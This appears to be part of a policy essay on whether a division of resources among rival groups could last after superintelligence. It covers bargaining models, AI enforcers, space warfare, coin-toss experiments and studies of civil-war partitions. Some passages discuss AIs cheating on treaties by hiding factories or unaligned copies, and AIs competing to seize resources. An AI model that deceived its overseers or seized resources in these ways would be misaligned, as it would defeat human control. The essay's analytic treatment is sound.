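A division of resources may not last even if it matches each side's power. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models a junta whose members divide the benefits of ruling according to their power and can attack one another at any time. Suppose two members have 60 and 40 percent of the power. If a power advantage counts for a lot in a fight, the stronger might win 69 percent of the time, so it would expect more from fighting than from its 60 percent share. If luck counts for a lot, the weaker might win 45 percent of the time,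 so it would expect more from fighting than from its 40 percent share. Unless each member's chance of winning exactly equals its share, one of them always wants to fight.

Three members can sometimes keep the peace, because a weak member who helps remove one rival may be removed next. But Polborn and Polborn found that this requires all three to differ substantially in power, and the outcomes of fights to be neither too predictable nor too random. They compare their results with the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death, when Stalin allied with some colleagues against others and then turned on his allies.

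The model leaves out the destruction caused by fighting and the option of buying off an attacker, both of which help states stay at peace. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.1, the stronger member in the first case would expect only 0.59 from a fight, so it would keep its 0.6. The model therefore fits superintelligence only if the winner of a fight over it would lose little.

### What the enforcer would have to prevent

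An enforcer would first have to stop any group from conquering the others, whether by force or by gradually outgrowing them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that captured enough energy in space, perhaps a billion times what the Earth receives from the Sun, could dominate others without any military action. The enforcer would therefore have to control who takes resources that nobody owns yet, as well as watch for invasions.

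The enforcer would also have to stop groups from threatening to harm things that other groups care about, as Alice did when she threatened to mistreat animals unless Bob paid her. This is harder to police than conquest, because Alice never touches Bob or his property. Forethought points out that blackmail law usually concerns harm to the victim, and that no legal system so far has drawn the line in a way that rules out this kind of threat.

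The enforcer would also have to tell a threat from an honest trade. In the earlier example, B paid A to drop a practice that A liked, whereas Alice would leave the animals alone if Bob didn't care about them. Both cases look the same from outside because someone does something objectionable and offers to stop for a price. An enforcer could tell them apart only by working out what Alice would have done if nobody could pay her.

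A small number of threats could do enormous damage. Forethought considers a future in which groups spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can. If good and bad uses of resources count equally, this lowers the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bad uses count a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, groups that refuse to make threats could lose most of what they have to groups that make them. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem closely, and that people are reluctant to publish on it because learning about such threats can make them more likely.

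Finally, the enforcer would have to prevent any act that could ruin everyone's share. One speculative example is a collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether a group could cause one. But if a thousand independent groups each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 63 percent. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to inspect what groups build inside their own territory, which is far more intrusive than guarding the borders between them.

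### A singleton that mostly stays out of the way

An authority able to do all of this comes close to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be one too.

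A singleton could act only as what Bostrom calls a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, so that its inhabitants hardly notice it. Many independent groups could pursue their own goals within it. Bostrom argues that a singleton could prevent dangerous arms races, as well as a race to colonise space that would waste the resources everyone was competing for. If people created it before anyone gained a decisive technological lead, it could also lead to a fairer distribution.

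He worried most that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. When a single state fails today, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its citizens a better way to live. None of these corrections would work against a bad singleton, which might also use surveillance and mind control to last forever. Dividing resources is supposed to avoid putting everything at risk at once, but a singleton that enforces the division brings that risk back.

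### Whether distance could replace the enforcer

Groups would need much less enforcement if they could easily defend their own territory. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, imagines two civilisations that each use all the energy of their home galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. If the defender had the advantage, violence wouldn't be worthwhile, so there would probably be little of it.

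One reason to expect this is that an invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the argument that attackers can launch their ships with equipment at home but can't count on similar equipment at the other end. They must therefore carry fuel for braking and use extra energy to accelerate it. By the relativistic rocket equation, a ship that slows to a stop from 90 percent of light speed, with exhaust leaving at 10 percent of light speed, needs about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives.

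Missiles, unlike an invading force, don't need to stop at their target, so destroying a distant territory may be much easier than capturing it. A defender with a small territory also gets little warning. Suppose a missile at 90 percent of light speed passes a sensor one light-hour from its target. The alarm takes 60 minutes to arrive and the missile takes about 67, so the defender has under seven minutes to react. If the sensor were a thousand light-years away, the defender would have about 111 years. A group with a large territory could therefore be quite safe, while a group with a single star system might not be. Dividing space among many small groups would create more vulnerable groups.

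The physics of space warfare is still disputed. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* reviews an essay by Beren Millidge that argues for a defender's advantage. The review finds an error of ten orders of magnitude in the optics and problems in several other steps, but concludes that the main claim may survive. Military writers disagree even about orbits that states already use. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that current technology favours attackers. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls this a misperception that drives states into a wasteful arms race by leading them to rule out ways of reassuring each other.

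If star systems were easy to defend, the first division of space would matter much more. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that whoever held the star systems at the start could keep them indefinitely, whether they got them by arriving first, at auction or through some agreed procedure. It estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy that humanity can reach. The settlement phase could therefore be short, and everyone would start it from the same solar system.

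Distance would not protect anyone in the early years of a partition. In an interview published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, partly because SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying. A partition would therefore need its enforcer most during those years, when power would also be shifting fastest.

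The enforcer might also have to expand into space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers defensive AIs that answer to human institutions such as police forces and governments. Those institutions may have no mandate to settle space, while a hostile AI would have no such limit and could grow stronger from the resources it found there. An enforcer with a fixed budget could fall behind in the same way, so the groups would have to increase its resources as their own grew.

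Even perfect borders would leave a shared enforcer with other tasks. Alice can mistreat animals inside her own galaxy however far away Bob is, and a collapsing vacuum would spread across every border.

### The enforcer needs values too

Any enforcer has to decide what a border protects. Suppose one group beams recruitment messages into another's territory, or copies its members a trillion times, or creates minds that its neighbours believe are suffering. The founders couldn't list every case in advance, so they would have to give the AI some standard for judging new ones. The standard would cover who counts as a party, what counts as harm, and how far the AI may restrict one group's freedom in order to protect another. This standard is a value target, and the groups have to share it because they must all live under it.

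So dividing resources still requires a small set of shared values. Nozick's minimal state required one too, since people have to agree on what counts as force, theft and fraud. An AI given shared values could also choose to divide resources. If Yudkowsky's AI set only a few background rules, as he guessed it might, it would behave much like a subtle enforcer.

The schemes still differ in how much people have to agree on. An enforcer needs a list of what nobody may do, and groups decide everything else for themselves. An AI with a full shared target needs a way to rank every possible use of the resources. Groups that disagree about worship, art or the best kind of life, but agree that nobody should attack anyone, will find it easier to agree on the list than on the ranking.

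But even a short list of rules can include one that the groups would fight over. In the earlier example, B valued a rule against a practice it abhors at 1, twice the value of its entire half of the resources. If the groups' deepest disagreements are about what others may do, dividing the resources moves the conflict to the rules without reducing it much.

A small mistake in the enforcer's goals would also do less damage than a similar mistake in a full set of shared goals. If the founders define harm slightly too broadly, the enforcer will ban some harmless activity, but each group will still use most of its share as it likes. With a full set of shared goals, a similar mistake could affect how the AI uses everything. This advantage disappears if the enforcer's goals are badly wrong, because an AI powerful enough to protect every group's share could also take it.

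### One handover or lasting compliance

With a shared value target, people have to trust the builders only once, to hand control to an AI with the agreed target. After that, the builders' honesty no longer matters. A division of resources without an enforcer depends on every strong group keeping its word for as long as the arrangement lasts.

If the handover has an 80 percent chance of going right, and each century brings a 1 percent chance that somebody will break the partition, the partition is safer for about 22 centuries. Its chance of surviving 100 centuries is only 37 percent. Satiable groups that mainly want safety for themselves and their grandchildren might reasonably choose the partition, whereas a group that cares equally about every century would choose the handover. The risk may not stay constant, though. If territory became easy to defend, most of the danger would come in the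 first few decades.

An AI enforcer changes this comparison because the groups would also have to build it correctly and hand over control only once. If people operated the enforcer, the groups would have to trust those people and their successors indefinitely. If it ran by itself, nobody could easily correct it, which is also the problem with Yudkowsky's one-way hatch.

A partition does make cheating easier to see, but that helps a group only if it can still do something about it.

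### Treaties written into AIs

*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how such an enforcer might work. It starts with a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution last:

1. The power trains an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI the means to do so. Every military and police AI must obey the constitution, and must detect and stop attempts to build AIs that don't.
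3. It stores copies of the enforcer in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original and has it check whether the working versions have drifted from their goals.

The last step would be like bringing back Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution meant. Two countries could write a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that better tools for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings could make this verification possible in principle. The treaty could also expire, which would make mistakes easier to live with.

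Such a treaty could give A and B the 5.5 they each wanted. A's growing strength would no longer frighten B, because A's own army would refuse to attack. But B would have to be sure that A had no secret factory building disloyal robots. The treaty would also need to cover every country able to build a rival force. And the countries would need to finish the verification tools before the balance of power shifted, but a race for AI leaves little time for that research.

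AIs might make the same sort of deal with each other, which some writers call a "values handshake". Two AIs with different goals estimate each side's odds of winning a war and agree on a compromise that reflects them. They then design a successor whose goal is that compromise, check each other's work, and hand it their weapons and factories at the same moment. This solves the commitment problem because the successor wants to carry out the deal. Critch's robot, which two owners build to serve them both, works on the same principle.

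The compromise could be a single plan or a division of resources. If both AIs have linear values and no hybrid good serves them both, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their values might give one side everything, so the AIs would do better to write each side's share into the successor's goal. The result could be called a partition with a shared enforcer or a shared goal whose content is a partition, with no practical difference between the two.

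Humans may be unable to make a reliable agreement to adopt a shared goal, because they can't read each other's goals. AIs could also cheat on such an agreement, for example by hiding a factory or a copy that still has the old goal. Even an honest deal between AIs protects people only if the AIs care about people when they make it. If AIs compete for a long time before they learn to make such agreements, the remaining AIs may be those that were best at seizing resources.

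### Whoever controls the enforcer

Whoever controls an enforcer that can defeat anyone already controls the resources that the agreement was meant to divide. Outside powers sometimes guarantee peace deals after civil wars, but everyone is a party to a dispute over superintelligence. One of the parties, or all of them together, would have to build the enforcer.

B needs very little suspicion to reject the enforcer. Suppose B thinks A may have secretly programmed it to serve A, in which case B would keep the 0.5 it gets now and get nothing later. Attacking now is worth 5.4 to B and an honest enforcer is worth 5.5, so B attacks if it puts the chance of sabotage above 2 percent. If war reduced each side's payoff by 2 instead of 0.1, B would tolerate a chance of up to 40 percent. The same figures apply to a shared target that promised B 5.5, if A might have slipped its own values into the AI.

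One advantage of a partition is that a group may be able to defend some of its territory against a corrupt enforcer. If B could hold on to half of its later share, the limits would rise from 2 to 4 percent and from 40 to 80 percent. But B would need weapons to do this, and an enforcer that lets B keep strong defences must let A keep them too.

The groups could build an enforcer that is weaker than all of them together. Suppose five groups each have strength 1, the enforcer has strength 2, and the stronger side always wins. The groups could overthrow a corrupt enforcer by 4 to 3 even if one of them took its side. But by the same margin, four groups could overthrow an honest enforcer and take the fifth group's share.

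## What laboratory experiments and surveys show

If the groups can't build an enforcer they all trust, they will have to rely on each other's promises. In Powell's model, a group that loses a lottery for the whole prize breaks its promise if it has any chance of winning a fight. In laboratory experiments with a one-dollar prize, people break their promises less often than the model predicts, but they may behave differently when the stakes are higher.

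### Accepting a lost coin toss

Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, paired up 198 students at an American university and had each pair play 30 rounds. In every round the two competed for 100 francs of laboratory currency, worth one dollar in total. They could toss a coin for the prize, but the result counted only if both then agreed to it. If either refused, they fought.

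Players who fought could each spend up to 100 francs, which they did not get back even if they won. A player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending, so someone who spent 30 francs against an opponent's 20 won 60 percent of the time. If both players care only about money, each should spend 25 francs. Each then has an even chance of winning 100 francs and an expected profit of 25, and together they waste half the prize. A player who loses the coin toss and accepts the result gets nothing, so every loser should refuse it and fight.

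Most of the students who lost the coin toss accepted. The computer tossed the coin automatically for 44 students. Another 62 could choose whether to toss it, and the other 92 had the same choice but paid 5 francs each if they did.

| Version | Rounds in which the pair tossed | Losers who accepted the result | Rounds settled without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic toss | 100% | 58% | 54% |
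| Optional, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Players who had paid for the toss kept their word more often. Kimbrough and colleagues think the payment worked as a signal, since a player who planned to ignore a bad result had little reason to pay. But so few pairs paid that this version had the most fighting. A treaty on superintelligence with demanding entry conditions, such as admitting foreign inspectors to every laboratory, might similarly increase trust among its members but reduce their number.

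Some pairs in the paid version avoided waste without tossing the coin. Pairs that never tossed it earned a combined 73 francs a round, because many of them spent very little on fighting. Five of these pairs averaged more than 90 francs, the most they could have made by paying for the toss and accepting it every time. Pairs that tossed in more than half the rounds earned 85 francs, and pairs that tossed only occasionally earned the least, 50. Rivals who hold back without any agreement can apparently do better than rivals who have an agreement but seldom use it.

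These results are more encouraging for lotteries than the theory was, but the setting was very favourable. A student who lost the first toss had 29 more with the same partner and could expect to win about half. Accepting every toss was much like agreeing to split $30 evenly, and a player who refused put the rest of that arrangement at risk. Someone who loses a draw for control of a superintelligence gets no further rounds. Only the final round of the experiment resembled such a draw. The averages above exclude it, along with the first four rounds, because behaviour shifted at the start and end of the game. Other cutoffs reportedly give the same conclusions, but adding one round in thirty would hardly change the averages, whatever happened in it.

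### When the coin toss is binding

Three of the same researchers also tested a binding coin toss. In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) recruited 180 students and made one player in each pair stronger. Each franc the stronger player spent counted as 1.5 francs in some pairs and 4 in others. The prize was again 100 francs. Only some pairs could agree to a fair coin toss before fighting.

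| Stronger player's advantage | Stronger player expects from fighting | Weaker player expects from fighting | Each expects from a fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 36 | 16 | 50 |
| 4 to 1 | 64 | 4 | 50 |

Both players should prefer the toss when they are nearly equal, but the stronger one should refuse it when they are not. The option of a toss reduced fighting in both cases, and reduced it more when the players were nearly equal. Some of these nearly equal players still fought, although both stood to gain from the toss and neither could cheat. This suggests that people may turn down a deal even when an enforcer makes it safe.

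The results for unequal pairs are more encouraging. Strong players often agreed to a fair toss even though fighting would have paid them more. This matters for any scheme that gives a powerful state no more weight than its population would justify. However, agreeing cost a strong player an average of 14 francs (56 cents), and the experimenters paid out on only four of the 30 rounds. A government asked to give up most of its influence over the future may be less willing to agree.

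In the model, a player who would win more than about 71 percent of fights does better by fighting than by accepting a fair coin toss. A biased coin can still benefit both players. In the 4-to-1 case, both gain from any coin that gives the stronger player between a 64 and 96 percent chance of winning. This is the same bargaining range as before, with chances of winning in place of shares.

The researchers see the same pattern in the Oracle at Delphi, which Greek cities consulted about disputes. They treat its yes-or-no answers as effectively random and argue that the cities accepted them because no city was much stronger than the rest. As Greece became a unified empire, rulers stopped using the oracle for politics. Greece changed in many other ways over those centuries, so this evidence is only suggestive. In one modern case, Sotheby's and Christie's played rock-paper-scissors for a contract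 to sell $17.8 million worth of art, though the loser had no way to take the paintings by force.

### A long future and a shrinking advantage

Players in the coin-toss experiments never grew stronger during a dispute. But a race for superintelligence could change the balance of power quickly. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested what people do when they can see such a change coming.

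In one experiment, 72 students played a game based on Fearon's account of preventive war. In each round, player A offered player B part of a one-dollar prize. B could accept the offer or force a lottery. The lottery cost each player 20 cents, and its winner took the whole prize in that round and every later one. B had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round, but only 30 percent from the second round on. After each round, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for half the students and a 70 percent chance for the other half.

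When the probability is 0.7, the game lasts 3.3 rounds on average. B's choice in the first round then looks like this:

- If B forces the lottery at once, it expects 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = $2.13.
- If A offers the entire prize and B accepts, B gets $1 now. A will offer only 24 cents in later rounds, because B will be weak by then, so B expects about $1.56 in all.

B should therefore fight whatever A offers. A binding promise could have satisfied both, but the rules of the game didn't allow one. If A had to give B 70 cents in every round, B would expect $2.33 and A would expect $1.00, compared with 80 cents from the lottery. When the probability of continuing is only 0.3, B has less to lose from being weak later, and a first offer of about 73 cents should be enough to prevent a fight.

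Each student played every other student in the session once, then played them all again. The table shows how often B rejected the first offer during the second pass, when the players had some experience.

| A's first offer | Short future (0.3) | Long future (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

The bottom row is the clearest test, because A offered about as much there as the theory requires in the short game. A longer future made people much more likely to reject these generous offers. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) found the same tendency in an experiment based on a different model.

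Experience didn't make the students more peaceful. During the first pass, they rejected 55 percent of all offers in the short game and 54 percent in the long one, and the gap opened only once they understood the game. Tingley also ran the long version with students taking a course in game theory. Those who had already heard the lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject the first offer than those who hadn't, though the difference could easily have been chance. If rival governments get better strategic advice from their AIs, they may see more clearly the advantage of attacking early.

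Many students also fought in the short game, where a deal was possible. Offers there averaged only 63 cents in the second pass. A partition of resources can fail in the same way if one side offers too little, even though both sides would have preferred a better offer to war.

Repetition kept the peace in the coin-toss experiment, but in Tingley's experiment the prospect of further rounds caused fights. The two games differed in what a loser could do next. In the coin-toss game, a player who broke a promise had to face the same partner a minute later. In Tingley's game, whoever won the lottery kept the prize and the loser had no further move, as would happen with a superintelligence that made its owner permanently dominant.

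Tingley didn't run a version with enforceable promises, so his results can't show how many of those fights an enforcer would have prevented. The arithmetic suggests an enforcer could have prevented all of them, but the real number would be lower, judging by the binding coin toss, where players sometimes fought even though both stood to gain from the toss.

### Things people refuse to sell

Everyone in these games preferred more money to less. But some conflicts are about things people won't sell, which anthropologists and psychologists call sacred values. People who hold such values don't treat an offer of payment as a price.

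In a 2007 study of Israelis and Palestinians, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found that offers of material compensation could harden opposition to a compromise. This can't happen in the bargaining model, where adding money to an offer never makes it less attractive. If such reactions are common, a group that offers resources in exchange for peace may do worse than one that offers nothing.

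*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) fits this into a broader theory of "devoted actors", people who hold certain values sacred and whose identity has fused with that of their group. Atran argues that threats and rewards, however large, have little effect on them. One of his main examples is Britain in May 1940. British planners expected to rescue only 30,000 to 50,000 soldiers from Dunkirk, and Hitler was willing to give Britain better terms than France. The War Cabinet still decided, before the evacuation was complete, not to negotiate.

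Atran mentions a simpler explanation, that nobody could trust Germany to keep a deal. He replies that France had as little reason to trust Germany and gave in anyway, because its politics were divided and its army demoralised. But Britain, unlike France, had the sea between itself and the German army. The two countries differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the outcome came from sacred values.

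He has stronger evidence that outsiders misjudge how hard people will fight. In 2022 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that he had doubted Ukraine's will to resist Russia, and called this "a bad assessment". American officials also overestimated how hard the Afghan and Iraqi armies would fight. Determined soldiers win more battles, so a hidden will to fight is partly hidden strength, which makes it harder for a mediator to handle than it might seem. A mediator who worked out each country's fair share of the galaxies by counting its chips and missiles could therefore be badly wrong.

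The success of a deal over superintelligence depends a lot on what the resources are meant to pay for. Nobody has to give up anything sacred to receive a guaranteed share of distant galaxies. But a government offered extra galaxies for accepting foreign control of its homeland would have to, and it might refuse, as Churchill's cabinet did. Paying a group to drop a practice carries the same risk. In the earlier example, B could buy off A's practice for about 0.056 of the resources. If the practice is part of A's religion, A might turn down half the resources and be angry that B asked.

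A shared target that adds up everyone's values also has this problem. In a weighted sum, a holy place has some finite value, so a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. Believers could reject the arrangement for that reason, even if the AI never came close to making the trade. Yudkowsky's version would do better, because his AI would act only where people broadly agree.

This evidence has limits. People risk nothing by telling a researcher that they would never accept a deal, and leaders who say so in public sometimes settle in private. The 2007 study also concerned a conflict that had already lasted for generations, whereas hardly anyone today thinks of a distant galaxy as holy. If territory comes to seem less divisible the longer people fight over it, as Hassner found, the best time to divide the galaxies is before anyone becomes attached to them.

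### What students with a few dollars can't test

Students in the first coin-toss experiment received about $25, including a $20 fee for taking part. Those in Tingley's experiment earned an average of $17 or $24, depending on the version. The small sums matter less than they might seem to, because the models depend on ratios, such as the cost of fighting relative to the prize. Fighting in Tingley's long game cost each player about 6 percent of everything there was to win, and multiplying both the prize and the cost by a thousand wouldn't change that. But larger sums couldn't reproduce the fear of being conquered, or the deaths that might make a leader hesitate. Leaders also risk other people's lives, whereas each student risked only their own dollar.

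It isn't clear which way using students biases the results. Tingley suspected that officials with experience of shifting power would learn the logic of his game sooner and so fight more early on. He also noted that his students leaned liberal, and that conservatives tend to be more willing to support preventive war. But politicians who have to deal with each other for decades might behave more like the pairs who kept accepting the coin. The players were also all human, while governments may leave much of the bargaining over superintelligence to AIs, which could be better than students at sticking to a strategy and spotting a bluff.

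The biggest gap in these experiments is that none offered players a shared set of values to aim for. The players all wanted francs or dollars for themselves, so they had no differing values to merge. The coin tosses provide some evidence about lotteries over control, and Tingley's game provides some about shares that nobody enforces. Neither shows whether people would hand a decision to a procedure that was said to work out what they all wanted.

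A simple experiment could test the worry that a shared target appeals to rivals only while they don't know what it will do. Researchers could pair people who support opposing causes, such as gun rights and gun control, and give each pair $1,000 for charity. Each pair could split the money, toss a coin for all of it, or give it to an AI adviser that has questioned both of them and will pick one plan for the whole sum. Some pairs would have to accept the adviser's plan unseen, while others could look at it first and back out. If the first group chose the adviser and the second group kept vetoing its plans, that would support the worry.

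## Whether territorial partitions ended wars

Hostile groups have often divided territory, usually after a civil war. The stakes were high, and both sides usually kept their armies and could have gone back to fighting, so these partitions are the closest thing to a real test of whether a division of resources lasts. Political scientists have disagreed about the record since the 1990s, partly because there are few cases and partly because they don't count the same ones.

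### Separating people who fear each other

In *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that an ethnic civil war can't end until the two populations live in separate regions that each can defend. He relied on the security dilemma, in which whatever one side does to protect itself looks to the other like preparation for an attack. Where two groups live in mixed villages and no government can protect both, whoever strikes first can drive out the other side's people before help arrives. Each group therefore has a reason to attack first, as in Fearon's example of the two gunslingers.

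Kaufmann thought that war also hardens identities. Stories of atrocities spread, and fighters treat people as enemies because of their ethnicity, whatever their opinions, so everyone has to side with their own group. He expected power-sharing to fail because it leaves the two groups within reach of each other. Once they live apart, he thought, neither group has its own people to rescue or the other's to expel. Even so, in *When All Else Fails* (1998), he recommended separation only where massive violence was otherwise almost certain.

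Radha Kumar took a much darker view of the history in *The Troubled History of Partition* (1997). In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, Sambanis (2000) cites her objections that forced movement causes immense suffering and that the new states may repress their remaining minorities much as the old state did. Some minorities usually do remain, and Donald Horowitz, an earlier writer on ethnic conflict, thought partition was unlikely to produce homogeneous states.

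Fearon raised a different objection in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004). If powerful countries support partition wherever violence reaches a certain level, they give every movement that wants a state a reason to reach that level. They also weaken the major powers' understanding, in place since the 1950s, that none of them will change borders by force. Kaufmann replied to earlier versions of the first worry that civil war is too destructive for an example abroad to start one. Studies that Sambanis cites found that such contagion is rare.

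### Counting the partitions

Sambanis listed 125 civil wars fought since 1944, each with more than 1,000 deaths. He classed 21 of them as partitions because their outcomes changed both the borders and where people lived. These included secessions that rebels won by force and divisions that both sides agreed on. He then checked whether war had returned.

| Years after the war | Partitions that failed to keep the peace | Other outcomes that failed to keep the peace |
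|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 21 (24%) | 27 of 104 (26%) |
| 5 | 5 of 19 (26%) | 24 of 95 (25%) |
| 10 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |

The same five wars apparently account for partition's failures in every row. Partition looks worse in the last row because those wars resumed early and stay in the count, while recent partitions that were still peaceful but less than ten years old drop out. The right-hand column is also flawed, since its 27 failures at two years include eight wars that had never stopped. Without those eight, the failure rate would be 20 percent.

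Sambanis also ran regressions, which compare wars while allowing for differences in length, death toll, outcome and national income. After an ethnic war, partition lowered the estimated chance of two years' peace by about 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 points lower to 30 points higher. He correctly concluded that partition doesn't significantly prevent a return to war, but his figures don't rule out a large benefit.

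Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same data. They counted a partition only if it created a new state that other countries recognised. That left seven partitions among 72 ethnic civil wars: Pakistan, Israel, Bangladesh, Namibia, Eritrea, Croatia and Bosnia. They also used a stricter test of peace, counting lower-level violence within two years as a failure, as well as full-scale war.

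Kaufmann focused mainly on where people lived, while Chapman and Roeder focused on institutions. They expected recognised partition to work better than either self-rule within one state or a breakaway region that nobody recognises, because two independent governments have few decisions left to make together and a leader who wants to fight must start a war across an international border. In their results, only recognised partition had a statistically clear effect.

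Peace held after six of their seven partitions, all except Palestine. With so few cases, reclassifying one war can change the result. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, in *What's in a Line?* (2009), reran the analysis with several changes. The table shows their estimates converted into the chance of peace after a partition, for a war that would have had a 50% chance of peace under a single central government. The z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers usually treat a z-score below about 2 as possibly due to chance.

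| Change to the analysis | Wars | Chance of peace with partition | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 99% | 2.7 |
| Only a return to full civil war counts as failure | 72 | 91% | 1.4 |
| Only wars over nationhood | 39 | 95% | 1.6 |
| Croatia reclassified | 72 | 92% | 2.1 |

The estimated benefit is large in every row, but two of the four rows fall below the usual threshold.

Estimates of whether partition prevents war can depend heavily on how the partition is dated, as in Croatia. Croatia seceded from Yugoslavia in 1991, and Serbs in its Krajina region then tried to secede from Croatia, in a war that lasted until 1995. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count two wars, so in their data the 1991 partition failed almost at once. Chapman and Roeder dated the partition to 1995, so in theirs the second war broke out without a partition and the peace that followed counted in partition's favor.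 Reclassifying Croatia alone cut their estimate of partition's effect by 44 percent.

Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, tested Kaufmann's idea that peace depends on the warring groups living apart. He built an index of how completely each partition had separated them and applied it to all civil wars that ended in partition between 1945 and 2004. Where the separation was complete, neither war nor low-level violence returned for at least five years. Partitions that left the groups mixed did worse, as did other ways of ending ethnic wars.

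Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that Johnson compared complete partitions only with incomplete ones, although his summary claims a broader comparison. When they counted only partitions with a very high degree of separation, their conclusions didn't change. The five-year limit may also make partition look more successful than it was. Eritrea became independent from Ethiopia in 1993 and, by their account, the populations separated completely, but the two countries fought a bloody border war from 1998 to 2000.

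Their own dataset had 145 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, with a strict list of 12 partitions and a lenient list of 22. They counted breakaway regions as well as recognised states, and included partitions even if no population had moved. They also counted a partition as a failure if the two new states went to war with each other or a new group started a war soon afterwards. Otherwise a complete partition could never fail, since two separate countries can't have a civil war with each other.

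With the strict list, the estimated odds of two years' peace were less than half as high after a partition as after other outcomes. With the lenient list, they were about a third higher. Neither result was close to statistically significant. The strict-list data are compatible with odds anywhere from a twentieth to four times those after other outcomes. National income and economic growth predicted peace much more reliably than partition did.

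### Which wars end in partition

Partition doesn't happen at random, so simply comparing wars that led to partition with wars that didn't can mislead. Sambanis found that partition was more common after ethnic and religious wars, after wars with more deaths and refugees, and after wars that ended in a rebel victory or an informal truce. Some of these tendencies bias the comparison against partition, and others in its favor.

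Partition can halve the risk that a war resumes and still look useless if mediators use it only in the worst wars. Suppose that 50 of 100 wars are mild, with a 10 percent chance of resuming, and 50 are severe, with a 40 percent chance. If mediators use partition in 20 of the severe wars and it halves the risk, four of those 20 resume, or 20 percent. Among the other 80, five mild wars and 12 severe ones resume, or 21 percent.

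Partition could appear to prevent wars from resuming even if it had no effect. For example, new borders might appear only where rebels had beaten the government too badly for it to recover. If 10 percent of those wars resumed, compared with 40 percent of the others, partition would seem to reduce the risk by three quarters, but the reduction would be due to the rebels' victory.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar wars. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl matched partitions with similar wars that ended in other ways and got much the same result as before. But they could match only on measured factors, such as deaths and income. Nobody has a measure of how much two peoples hate each other, or how sure a beaten army is that it would lose again. Sambanis also looked for factors that affect whether a country gets partitioned but not whether war returns. These would have let him isolate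 the effect of partition, but he found that good ones were very hard to find.

### India, Cyprus and Czechoslovakia

When Britain left India in 1947, India and Pakistan became separate countries, with a border drawn mainly along religious lines. Millions of people fled across it, and many were killed on the way. Sambanis uses India as an example of how partition may cause some of the violence that researchers think led to it.

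After partition, India and Pakistan both claimed Kashmir, whose Hindu ruler joined India though most of its people were Muslim. By 2009, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl counted three wars between the two countries, plus two decades of insurgency in Kashmir. Bengalis who fled the new East Pakistan settled in India's north-east, and their arrival set off an insurgency in Tripura. Yet the partition of India counts as a success in both Sambanis's data and Chapman and Roeder's, because the war that ended in 1948 didn't resume within two years.

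Pakistan split in 1971, when the east became Bangladesh. The two countries haven't fought since, but fighting would be difficult because India lies between them.

Cyprus's 1960 constitution divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Fighting broke out in 1963 when Greek Cypriots tried to change it, and over 30 percent of Turkish Cypriots moved into enclaves that they ran and defended themselves. Both sides then built fortifications against each other, including 182 new positions within six months in 1967. The UN secretary-general reported that the enclaves' defences were keeping tension high, much as the security dilemma would predict.

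In 1974 officers from Greece staged a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded and took about 40 percent of the island. Greek and Turkish Cypriots were then almost completely separated, and there has been no war since. Johnson sees this as evidence for separation, because the partial partition of the 1960s failed and the complete one held. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that the two groups had hardly fought each other between 1968 and 1974, although many still lived close together, and that outsiders started the war. They think peace since then has depended partly on Turkey's superior forces and on pressure from NATO, which includes both Greece and Turkey. Separation and Turkish troops arrived at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from Cyprus which of them kept the peace.

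The line dividing Cyprus has also never become an agreed border. Almost no country except Turkey recognises the northern state. In 1997 the Greek Cypriot government tried to buy advanced air-defence missiles from Russia. The north, with Turkey's backing, blocked the purchase because it would have upset the balance of power. Turkey acts as an enforcer but is also a party to the dispute.

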